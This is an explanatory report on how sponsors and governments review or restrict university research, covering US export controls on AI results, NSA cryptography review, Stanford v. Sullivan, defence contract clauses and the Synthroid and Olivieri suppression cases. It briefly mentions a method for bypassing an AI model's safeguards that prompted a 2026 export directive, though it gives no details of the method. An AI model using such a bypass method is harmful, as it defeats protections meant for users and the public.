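Suppose the university signs the contract with the company's extra sentence on 1 September 2026, and the group includes a doctoral student who is an Indian citizen on a student visa. The company must agree before the group releases any result that could enable serious harm, and the company judges which results those are, so the group cannot be sure that it is free to publish anything. The safe assumption is that the whole project has lost the exemption.

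The results are now subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything in the United States that is not specifically excluded. Sharing the group's new training method with the student in October is a deemed export to India if the method counts as "technology" under the regulations.

Under BIS regulations, being "subject to the EAR" does not by itself mean that a licence is required. Whether one is required usually depends on the Commerce Control List, which specifies items and the reasons for controlling them, and on whether those reasons apply to the person's country. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99, and normally needs no licence unless the recipient, the destination or the intended use is a problem. A general method for training a model to find bugs would probably be EAR99, in which case the student can carry on working.

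On 1 March 2027 the group sends the company its paper, and on 20 March the company agrees to its release, so the paper is exempt again from that date. In this version the safety clause has created some paperwork for the university, because someone had to classify the training method and then each important new result, and check the nationality of everyone who might see them.

In a different example, the company makes processors, the project trains a model to help design advanced chips, and the student is a Chinese citizen. Some technology for developing and producing semiconductors is on the control list, and China is subject to far more of the controls than India. If the group's results fall under an entry on that list, the university may need a licence before the student sees them. Not every control applies to deemed exports, so someone has to check the entry. Without the safety clause,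 the results would have been exempt whatever the student's nationality, although the company's own design data would still have needed a check.

Few universities would put a student through this. UIDP's accord notes that universities obtain relatively few export licences, that their facilities are generally open to the whole research community, and that their policies do not permit limits on participation by citizenship. Most contracts offices would probably refuse a clause like this one before anyone had looked up the classification, even for a project where losing the exemption would make almost no practical difference.

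### Which AI results need a licence

The control list briefly had an entry for AI models. In January 2025, BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight dual-use models, according to the abstract in the Federal Register. A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not publicly released the weights. Few university groups could have trained such a model, and the control would not have covered a group that published its weights.

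Entry 4E091 hardly operated. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 an interim final rule formally removed the entry and most of the rest of the earlier rule. The new rule, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), concentrates on advanced chips and related software and technology. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

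Of the hazardous AI results described at the start, a method for defeating the safeguards of many models has no obvious entry on the list. The weights of a biological design model as such have had none since November, although information needed to develop a controlled biological item could fall under the entry for that item. An attack on encryption comes closest to being covered, because the list includes some software for breaking encryption. Evidence that a product is dangerous would almost never be covered. Under the rules as they stood in December 2026, most hazardous AI results would therefore not need a licence even without the exemption.

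### A licence requirement by letter

The government can suddenly change those rules for a single model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the company's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the method narrow and no more dangerous than what other public models could already do.

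BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

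On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to be released to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The withdrawal expressly covered deemed exports, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

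It is unclear whether using a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably isn't. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government's best counterargument is that distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, extracts part of what the original model can do. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

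The university is in a harder position if it holds the weights itself. The essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, since the weights and architecture together are the working model. A foreign student who can copy a laboratory's unpublished weights has therefore received much more, in legal terms, than one who uses a commercial chatbot.

The exemption matters most when BIS issues an "is informed" letter of this kind. Such letters work on items that are subject to the EAR. Results that a group is free to publish, and intends to publish, are not subject to the EAR, so BIS would have difficulty using a letter against them. Results under a sponsor's safety veto have no such protection. A university that accepted the veto because its technology was EAR99 would be relying on a classification that the government could quickly override, with consequences for every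 foreign member of the group.

BIS had not amended section 734.8 by August 2026, ten years after the current wording took effect. The more immediate pressure on international research came from a US funding rule proposed that summer. The rule could sharply restrict federally funded collaboration with China, and critics warned of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientists, according to *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The rule would leave the export exemption in place.

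### The European and British exemptions

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 and Britain's rules, which derive from an earlier EU version, both exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed mainly at a specific practical aim. Unlike the US exemption, the research exemption in these rules depends on the purpose of the work and not on whether the researchers have accepted a sponsor's restrictions. Neither system has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so teaching a foreign student on campus is not normally an export, although Britain controls some transfers within the country where weapons of mass destruction are involved.

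A safety clause would therefore usually leave a British or European university's legal position unchanged. But a company-funded AI project aimed at a product may not count as basic research, even if the researchers intend to publish. If the results included listed technology, the researchers might need a licence to send the manuscript to a foreign journal. The Dutch government insisted on such a licence in 2012 for a paper on bird flu.

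## Government review of papers: cryptography, Stanford v. Sullivan and current grant terms

Companies have rarely reviewed university papers for public safety, but the US government has tried to do so several times. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to read cryptography papers before publication, and the dispute ended in a voluntary review scheme. A decade later a federal health institute demanded the right to approve findings about an artificial heart, and Stanford University sued and won.

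### The NSA and academic cryptography

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In the 1970s, university computer scientists began publishing powerful encryption methods. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn that their existing codes were weak. It also feared that published research might help others break American codes. Encryption equipment stays in service for decades, so a new theoretical result could shorten the life of machines already in use.

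Wallerstein also gives the case against secrecy, which was that businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications and would be exposed to fraud and foreign sabotage without strong civilian encryption. A similar argument applies to AI tools that find software flaws, because defenders need them as much as attackers do.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included several important cryptography papers. Joseph Meyer, a member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to warn that presenting them might break arms-export law. The institute went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would support them legally. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his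 own initiative.

The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device that the university was trying to patent. He could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years for telling anyone except federal agents about it. The office gave no reasons and did not say how long the order would last or how to appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after widely reported protests.

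### Conditions on science grants

In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, agreed to send the NSA any proposals on cryptography. NSF kept the final decision and would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The NSA believed that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men contact the agency about funding instead.

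NSF funded Adleman that December, but with a new condition. He had to immediately report any result that might need to be classified as a government secret and let NSF review it before release. NSF had 60 days to complete the review, after which he was free to publish. If the government classified a result, he had to help secure the notes and papers.

MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so it considered the condition unnecessary, and it thought that letting a grant require this would violate its policy. After negotiation the two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest received the grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

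### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, with NSF money, set up a group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered a compulsory system but rejected it because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary one.

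The group's proposal appeared in a computing journal as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981). The NSA would consult the technical societies, decide which research areas to cover, and invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to comply, even after an appeal.

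Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the report as evidence that the government needed controls. Congress never made review compulsory, but the government continued to use export controls against encryption code into the 1990s. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of papers, and review clauses in research contracts, among the causes of conflict between academics and the government.

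By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged that two had national security implications, and according to Wallerstein everyone was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Participation was substantial, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. The figures give little information about authors who chose not to send their papers, who may have been the least willing to change them.

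The NSA was less satisfied with the scheme. It worried that the scheme set a precedent, and that papers were already with a journal's referees by the time the agency read them. It most feared a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, that would do serious damage before anyone could stop it. The agency expected this to become more likely as private companies took more interest in cryptography and more researchers entered the field.

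In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on fast encryption software. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group, and the paper appeared at a conference the following year. By then cryptography was a commercial field with many more researchers, and an informal arrangement with one agency could not have covered it.

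Wallerstein had doubted from the start that other fields could copy the scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other. The NSA used cryptography itself and could judge the papers expertly, and few of them caused it any problem. AI has far more researchers, and judging its various hazards would take several agencies. A sponsor reviewing one project is in some ways closer to the NSA's position, because it will see only a handful of papers and may know the subject well.

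### Stanford refuses an approval clause

In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the federal National Institutes of Health, announced a five-year research project on an artificial heart device. Two universities would receive about $1.5 million each. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost twenty years, applied in October. In the proposal, Stanford objected to a confidentiality clause.

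The clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). If the contracting officer, who managed the contract, objected, the researcher could file a claim. The officer then had 60 days to decide the claim, and the decision was final unless the researcher sued.

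The clause at issue in Stanford v. Sullivan was, on paper, a safety clause. It covered "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could lead people to wrong conclusions and so threaten public health, but also findings that might adversely affect the agency itself. Stanford did not contest the parts that protected patients' personal information and companies' proprietary information.

In June 1990 the institute sent Stanford the contract. Stanford signed it on condition that the two sides settle the dispute over the clause, but they could not agree. At the end of August the institute withdrew the contract, and a week later gave the work to St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection. Companies and government agencies alike can often find another university when one resists their terms.

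### The court's reasoning

Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford on 26 September 1991. The clause was a prior restraint, a government power to stop speech before it happens, and American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. Greene held that the First Amendment protects scientific expression as it does political and artistic expression, even if the restraint is only temporary. The government conceded that it could not have imposed this rule on scientists it did not fund, so the court had to decide whether funding the research gave it that power.

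A few months earlier, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had upheld a rule that stopped staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion. The government argued that *Rust* also covered its research contracts. Greene was bound by *Rust* but found two reasons in the Supreme Court's opinion why it did not apply.

The first was that the clinic rule restricted only the funded project. Clinic staff could still discuss abortion through separate programs, but the Stanford researchers could not discuss their preliminary findings without permission, even on their own time or with other funding. Greene reasoned that the clause could not be limited to knowledge gained on the project, because separating what Oyer had learned there from what he already knew would require an intolerable inquiry into his thoughts.

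The second reason was that *Rust* had treated universities as a special case in which the government may not attach vague or overbroad speech conditions to its funding. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, how likely a threat to health had to be, and what counted as an adverse effect on the agency. The officer who would answer these questions was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist. A careful university would therefore publish only what the officer had approved, and the stated limits would hardly restrict the officer's power in practice.

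The government said it wanted to protect patients from false hope. Greene called this "a strange and attenuated way of protecting health and safety", and noted that only twenty of the devices would be available, under strict controls. The ruling therefore does not settle how a court would treat a precisely worded clause aimed at a serious danger. Greene ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the approval requirement.

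### Later cases

Other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on a publication clause in a university research contract. Two of its later decisions help Stanford's side. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001) it struck down limits on the arguments that federally funded legal-aid lawyers could make, and explained *Rust* as a case in which the government used clinics to deliver its own message. A professor's paper is hard to describe as the government's message.

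In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the court held that the government may define the programs it pays for but may not use the money to control speech outside them, though it admitted that the line is hard to draw. A government lawyer could argue that releasing a project's results is part of the project, so Greene's first reason seems weaker than his second, which is based on vagueness and the special position of universities.

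Government employees have much less protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writings for review. In the Stanford case the government suggested that restricting the scientists through a contract was less objectionable because it could have hired them as employees. Greene rejected this argument because the government could make it about almost any activity it funds.

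### Why the ruling does not limit companies

The First Amendment restricts government, so it does not stop a company from insisting on approving papers. If a manufacturer of heart devices had demanded the same clause, Stanford could have declined the contract, but it could not have asked a court to order the manufacturer to fund the research without the clause. The limits on private sponsors come from other sources, including university policy, tax law and the export exemption.

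The government might not be able to avoid the ruling in Stanford v. Sullivan by working through a company. If a federal agency required AI developers to put an approval right in their university contracts, a university could argue that the government was responsible for the restraint. If a state university, which is itself part of government, punished a professor for publishing without a sponsor's consent, the professor might have a constitutional claim against the university, although not against the sponsor.

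Greene's questions about vagueness are still useful to anyone drafting a private contract, even though the constitutional rule does not apply to such contracts. A clause covering results that "could enable serious harm" raises the same doubts about how likely the harm must be and who judges it. Like Greene's prudent grantee, a cautious university would release nothing the sponsor had not cleared.

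### The Defense Department's disclosure clause

Many Defense Department (DoD) contracts still include an approval clause, 252.204-7000, from DFARS, the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, which took effect in February 2026, requires contracting officers to use the clause when a contractor will have or produce unclassified information that may be "sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". The department revised these rules again in July, but the requirements on safeguarding information are largely unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026).

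The contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract outside its own organisation, in a paper, a conference talk or any other medium, without the contracting officer's written approval. It must ask at least 10 business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply and does not list permitted reasons for refusing, so it is broader than the clause Greene struck down.

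Information that was already public is exempt. So are the results of a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, after the department and the researchers have negotiated its scope. Such a project may not involve any "covered defense information", which includes government-controlled technical information with military or space uses.

If the company in the bug-finding example wins a Defense Department contract and hires the university as a subcontractor, the company must include a similar clause in the subcontract. To post its paper on 5 May 2027, the group must then get a request to the contracting officer, through the company, by 21 April and wait for an answer, however long it takes. The group can post the paper without asking if the officer has determined in writing that the university's part is fundamental research, so it needs that determination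 before it signs the subcontract.

### How universities won the exception

The fundamental research exception came after years of complaints. Brickley's *Contract conflicts* reports that Duke University used to receive about one government contract a year that required prepublication review of unclassified basic research, but received four in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

COGR and the Association of American Universities (AAU) then collected examples from their members. Their task force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* analysed 138 awards with restrictive terms. Of these, 105 proposed limits on publication, and nearly half of those (47) used the Defense Department's standard clause. Most of the other 33 restricted the participation of foreign nationals. The count covers only problems that universities reported, so it does not show how common such terms were among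 all federal awards.

Negotiations took more than a month in 75% of cases, and three to six months or longer in 25%, according to slides by COGR. Such delays may take up much of a project's first year or force a student to find another project. The task force asked the department to stop requiring contractors to pass the clause down to subcontractors. According to the slides, the White House science office appreciated the data, but policy did not change.

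A follow-up, COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), recorded continuing concern that agencies were adding such clauses to basic research awards. According to an AAU notice, DoD said around the same time that it would not restrict the release of basic and applied research results unless they were classified or another law required the restriction. The May 2010 memorandum repeated this policy, and an August 2013 rule (DoD 2013) changed the clause to implement the department's guidance on fundamental research.

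Companies must still pass the clause down, so a university subcontractor depends on the company to raise the issue with the contracting officer, who may never have dealt with the university directly. The company has little reason to delay its own contract over a partner's right to publish.

### DARPA's division of AI projects

DARPA, the department's agency for advanced research, funds a good deal of university work on AI. Its calls for proposals commonly ask applicants whether they consider their work fundamental, but the agency decides. Within one project, the company's part can be restricted and the university's part open. Those doing restricted work must get DARPA's clearance before they publish.

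In AI, the line between fundamental research and other work often falls between a general method and its use in a particular system. A university studying how to protect image-recognition models from tampering is probably doing fundamental research, but a company testing the same protection on a military drone probably is not.

Sorting the work in advance lets students and professors know which rules apply before they commit to a project, and it usually keeps the university's part within the export exemption. But nobody can be sure at the start what a project will find, and if an open project produces a hazardous method, the disclosure clause gives DARPA no right to hold back the paper.

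The government's remaining tool is classification, as the 1985 directive intended. But the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports that advances in biology, which make experiments easier to reproduce, have raised doubts about whether classification is the right test. Research on dangerous pathogens now has its own award terms. AI has a similar problem, since a reader can often run published code immediately.

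### Horizon Europe's security recommendations

Horizon Europe also screens projects for security problems before they begin, but it can restrict particular results and leave the rest open. Funded universities and companies must normally publish their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property protection, security rules and legitimate interests (European IP Helpdesk, 2023).

Every applicant completes a security self-assessment, according to DG Migration and Home Affairs (2021), the European Commission department that handles internal security. The questions cover possible misuse of the results as well as classified information. Commission staff screen the answers. Proposals that raise concerns, and all proposals on topics the Commission has flagged as sensitive, go to a panel of security experts from the member states. Many of these experts work for national security authorities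 or interior ministries. They consider only security, not commercial secrets.

Applicants with sensitive material must complete a form called *Security issues information*, describing how someone might misuse the results and listing the information that needs limited circulation (EU Grants, 2022). The list typically includes weaknesses in existing systems or critical infrastructure. Researchers might restrict who sees a report, or publish a version with less detail or a fictional scenario.

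If the experts recommend restrictions, the grant agreement makes them binding. *Annex 5 Specific Rules* (2022) requires the researchers to handle the listed information as recommended and to get the funder's written approval before disclosing it. The funder's approval right covers only that information. If a European version of the bug-finding project tested its model on hospital networks, the list might include the flaws found in them. The group could still publish its training method and test scores.

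Results may be restricted for strategic reasons as well as to prevent harm. In the space programme, participating countries may wish to limit access to certain results because the EU wants to be strategically independent, according to *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content* by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages some of these grants. A private sponsor could similarly mix commercial reasons with safety reasons if its contract let it restrict "sensitive" results without defining the word.

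### Deadlines, scope and the right to decide

The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's 1980 grant to Adleman | Results that might need classification | 60 days | The researcher, unless the government classifies the result |
| Public Cryptography Study Group | Cryptography papers, in areas the NSA chooses after consultation | Prompt return, with no fixed limit | The author |
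| Heart institute's clause | Preliminary findings that could mislead the public or harm the agency | 45 days' notice, then 60 days to decide a claim | The contracting officer, unless the researcher sues |
| Defense Department's clause | All unclassified information about the contract, except fundamental research | 10 business days' notice, with no deadline for a reply | The contracting officer |
| Horizon Europe | Sensitive information identified before the grant begins | Experts report before the grant begins | The funder |

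A short deadline was not enough to make a review acceptable. The heart institute's two review periods total 105 days, less than the 120 days the University of Michigan allows an ordinary company. Stanford sued because the official could still refuse publication after those 105 days, and on vague grounds. NSF's 60-day review caused less trouble because afterward only classification, which is legally defined, could stop a paper.

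Researchers accepted the cryptography scheme most readily because they kept the final decision. The NSA's main complaint was that, for the same reason, the scheme could not have stopped an author determined to publish a dangerous breakthrough. The same conflict arises with a safety clause in a company's contract, since authors can ignore the sponsor if the clause only lets it comment.

The right to appeal also matters, especially when the reviewer is worried about its own reputation. In Times Higher Education's *Funder review rights ‘leave researchers in impossible position’*, a researcher named Brandenburg describes a government agency that demanded changes to fairly uncontentious material, apparently because it feared bad publicity. He says that these reviews often work well, but that some agencies give themselves a blanket right to edit or restrict any publication, and that researchers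 have no one to complain to when something goes wrong. The cryptography group had at least provided a committee for such disputes, although the government appointed all five members.

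## The Synthroid study: a sponsor's veto over an unwelcome result

In January 1995 Boots Pharmaceuticals used a consent clause to stop a University of California paper twelve days before a medical journal was due to publish it. The paper found that cheaper drugs worked as well as Synthroid, the company's thyroid treatment. Boots was a private company, so the researchers could not use the constitutional argument that had won Stanford its case, and the paper was not published for another two years.

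### A comparison that both sides expected Synthroid to win

People with an underactive thyroid take levothyroxine, a synthetic copy of a hormone the gland makes. Synthroid was the first levothyroxine product and dominated an American market worth $600 million a year. In *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, Rennie (1997) described that market as essentially unregulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no approved standard for deciding whether one brand could replace another, and Synthroid's maker claimed that rival products were not equivalent.

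In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about a new study. The year before, Dong had published a letter showing that the hormone content of thyroid products varied widely and recommending two brands, including Synthroid. Flint and Dong both expected the study to favour Synthroid.

*Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) compared Synthroid with another brand and two generics in 22 women. Each woman took all four products in random order, for at least six weeks each, and the main investigators did not know which she was taking. The researchers measured how much hormone reached the blood, how high its level peaked and how quickly. Under the FDA's general test, two products are equivalent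 if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Every pair passed, with a range of 0.95 to 1.07, and Dong and colleagues concluded that most patients could switch between the products.

The researchers estimated that switching could save $356 million a year, which Rennie describes as the saving if the other products replaced Synthroid. The Los Angeles Times (1997) says the estimate assumed generics for only half of the 15 million prescriptions filled each year, but that would mean saving about $47 on each, more than the $40 average price implied by a $600 million market. Boots had the results by the end of 1990, more than six years before they were published, so the delay could have cost patients and insurers up to about $2 billion. The true cost was surely lower, because many doctors would have been slow to switch.

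### The clause and the four-year dispute

In May 1988, Dong had signed a combined protocol and contract that made the data she obtained confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University rules forbade such a clause, since they allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment and another 60 for a patent filing. Dong had assumed the clause was routine, and such clauses were in fact common, partly because the university did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993.

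After receiving the results, Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent four years trying to discredit the study. It listed scores of alleged flaws in the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and the statistics, and complained that the researchers had skipped procedures the protocol did not require. It also alleged ethical problems without specifying them. Yet its staff had inspected the work about three times a year, and the company had agreed to the statistical methods in advance.

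Boots complained to the chancellor, all the vice chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. UCSF asked for specific allegations it could formally investigate, but the company did not respond. Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, which had accepted the paper, so he was hardly neutral, but the university had reached its own conclusion before the journal was involved.

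Dong's group made many changes to meet the company's objections and sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. Five expert reviewers, some of them consultants to Boots, read it, and the journal accepted it that November. Dong withdrew it on 13 January 1995.

### Why the university backed down

The university's lawyers first told Dong that she should not have signed the clause, but that it was unlikely to cause trouble because such contracts had never prevented publication. A new lawyer then concluded that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. UCSF held that the signed contract overrode its faculty's general right to publish and any concern for public health. It also feared large damages because Boots was about to be sold. The German chemical company BASF bought the company two months later for $1.4 billion.

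Rennie also sets out the first lawyer's view that Flint had chosen a university knowing its researchers had a duty to publish, and that the clause conflicted with university rules and with the purpose of the rest of the contract. The university could have asked a court to rule on whether the clause was reasonable before anyone published. The idea was dropped because the researchers feared a long case in which they might have to defend themselves. The company prevailed just by threatening to sue, and no court ever ruled on the clause.

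The secrecy also made it hard for other scientists to help. The American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask the company to release the paper, but its members could not judge work they had not seen. The senior author stayed away from the meeting, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the paper. The motion narrowly failed. The association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that by then owned Synthroid.

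Meanwhile, company employees published their own 16-page analysis of the UCSF data without crediting the people who had collected them. The employees listed 18 "major study limitations" and reached the opposite conclusion. The lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed the analysis.

Press coverage and pressure from the FDA eventually led Knoll to relent. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. The agency objected that the company had used a weaker study to suggest that Synthroid was superior, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed later that month not to block the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside an apology from the company.

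### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

A similar dispute in Toronto concerned a risk to patients. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the iron that builds up in people who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex sponsored two trials. Its 1993 contract for one trial let it control the release of data during the trial and for a year afterwards, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The 1995 contract for the other, a long-term study, had no confidentiality clause, according to an independent inquiry report that CAUT published in 2001.

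Early in 1996 Olivieri found signs in the long-term study that the drug was losing its effect, which could expose patients to organ damage from iron. The hospital's research ethics board agreed that she had to tell them. Apotex disputed the finding, ended both trials on 24 May and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else. In February 1997 she identified a second possible risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and told patients and regulators despite further legal warnings.

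Neither the hospital nor the university gave her effective support until early 1999. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex since 1991, and in the spring of 1998 the two agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. They suspended the talks that autumn, after the dispute became public, and resumed them in 1999, but Apotex withdrew from the agreement later that year. The inquiry recommended that universities adopt policies to prevent fundraising from weakening their defence of academic freedom.

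CAUT points out elsewhere that no confidentiality clause covered the research in which Olivieri found the risks. Apotex's warnings still made it harder for her to publish and speak about the risks. A contract without a confidentiality clause may therefore not be enough to protect a researcher, who would be safer with an express right to report risks.

Other researchers later disputed the liver finding, and the FDA approved deferiprone in 2011. The inquiry's central argument doesn't depend on who was right. Participants must hear about any risk an investigator has reasonable grounds to suspect, because otherwise their consent is no longer informed. In a response that CAUT also published, one critic complained that the inquiry had failed to address the central ethical problem, since ethics is about choosing between conflicting interests.

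### Suppression in the name of safety

Both companies said they were protecting patients. Apotex said it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". Carter Eckert, the president of Boots, told the Wall Street Journal that he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Eckert's concern had some basis, because doctors have to adjust levothyroxine doses carefully, and a patient who switches to a weaker product can fall ill.

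This makes Synthroid the hard case for anyone who wants sponsors to review papers for safety. If Dong's contract had allowed the company to withhold results only when publication threatened serious harm, Eckert could have given the same reason, and the company would have had a more respectable clause behind it. UCSF's lawyers were already unwilling to fight a clause that broke the university's own rules, and they would probably have been even less willing to fight that one.

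A safety review would exclude the Synthroid argument if it were limited to whether a correct result would help someone cause serious harm. Boots claimed that the paper was wrong and that doctors would act on it, much as the heart institute worried that Stanford's preliminary findings would mislead the public. A dual-use result, by contrast, is dangerous because it is right and someone can use it to do harm. Referees and published criticism can deal with errors, but not if a sponsor keeps the paper secret.

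Even this limit would not settle every AI case. Suppose the model in the bug-finding example finds a serious flaw in the sponsor's own network software. Publishing the details would help attackers, but the sponsor's customers need to know the flaw exists. The company could sincerely ask for a delay and also profit from it, especially if it were about to be sold, as Boots was. It might have good reason to withhold the technical details for a while, but that wouldn't justify suppressing the warning.

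### Journal rules, registration and university policy

Medical journals had some leverage because academics need to publish in them. In 2001 the editors of leading journals issued a joint statement on sponsorship. Their committee now advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish the results as they choose. This advice encourages universities to refuse vetoes when they negotiate contracts, but it does little for someone in Dong's position, whose obstacle was the sponsor rather than the journal.

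According to Psychiatric News (2005), journals and drug companies agreed to register all trials beyond the earliest phase in public databases before the trials began, so that readers could compare a paper with the original plan. A 2007 US law also required the main results of many trials to be posted publicly. Registration does not remove a sponsor's veto, but it lets outsiders see that a study took place and makes a missing paper easier to notice.

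AI research mostly lacks this protection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that journals publishing research on technology do not typically require registration, even for experiments on how products affect health. A register could be useful for hazardous results because it can record that a project exists and that someone is holding back a paper, without revealing the dangerous details.

The University of Toronto also changed its rules, announcing in 2001 that it and its affiliated hospitals would no longer accept confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. UCSF was in a stronger position in its next dispute. In September 2000 the company Immune Response began a $7 million legal action after UCSF researchers published negative results on its experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to let the company add its own statistical analysis to the paper,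 and the company had withheld some of the data. The dispute ended after the university counterclaimed that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

### How well the reforms worked

A Duke University team surveyed 108 American medical schools soon after the editors' statement. At the median school, only 1% of contracts required that authors reporting on multi-site trials have independent access to all the data, according to Duke Health. For institutions that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50%.

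In 2004 Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked senior administrators at 122 medical schools which contract terms their offices would accept. According to the blog post *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005), 107 replied, a response rate of 91% after excluding four schools that did no clinical research. About 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish results. This is a clear improvement on UCSF in 1988, but about one school in seven still did not rule out such terms.

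Croasdale (2005) reported in *Drug trial agreements called into question* that many schools allowed sponsors to influence papers in other ways. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, which the UCSF vaccine researchers had refused to allow. These figures come from a survey of what administrators said they would approve, and they may have signed less strict terms when a large contract was at stake.

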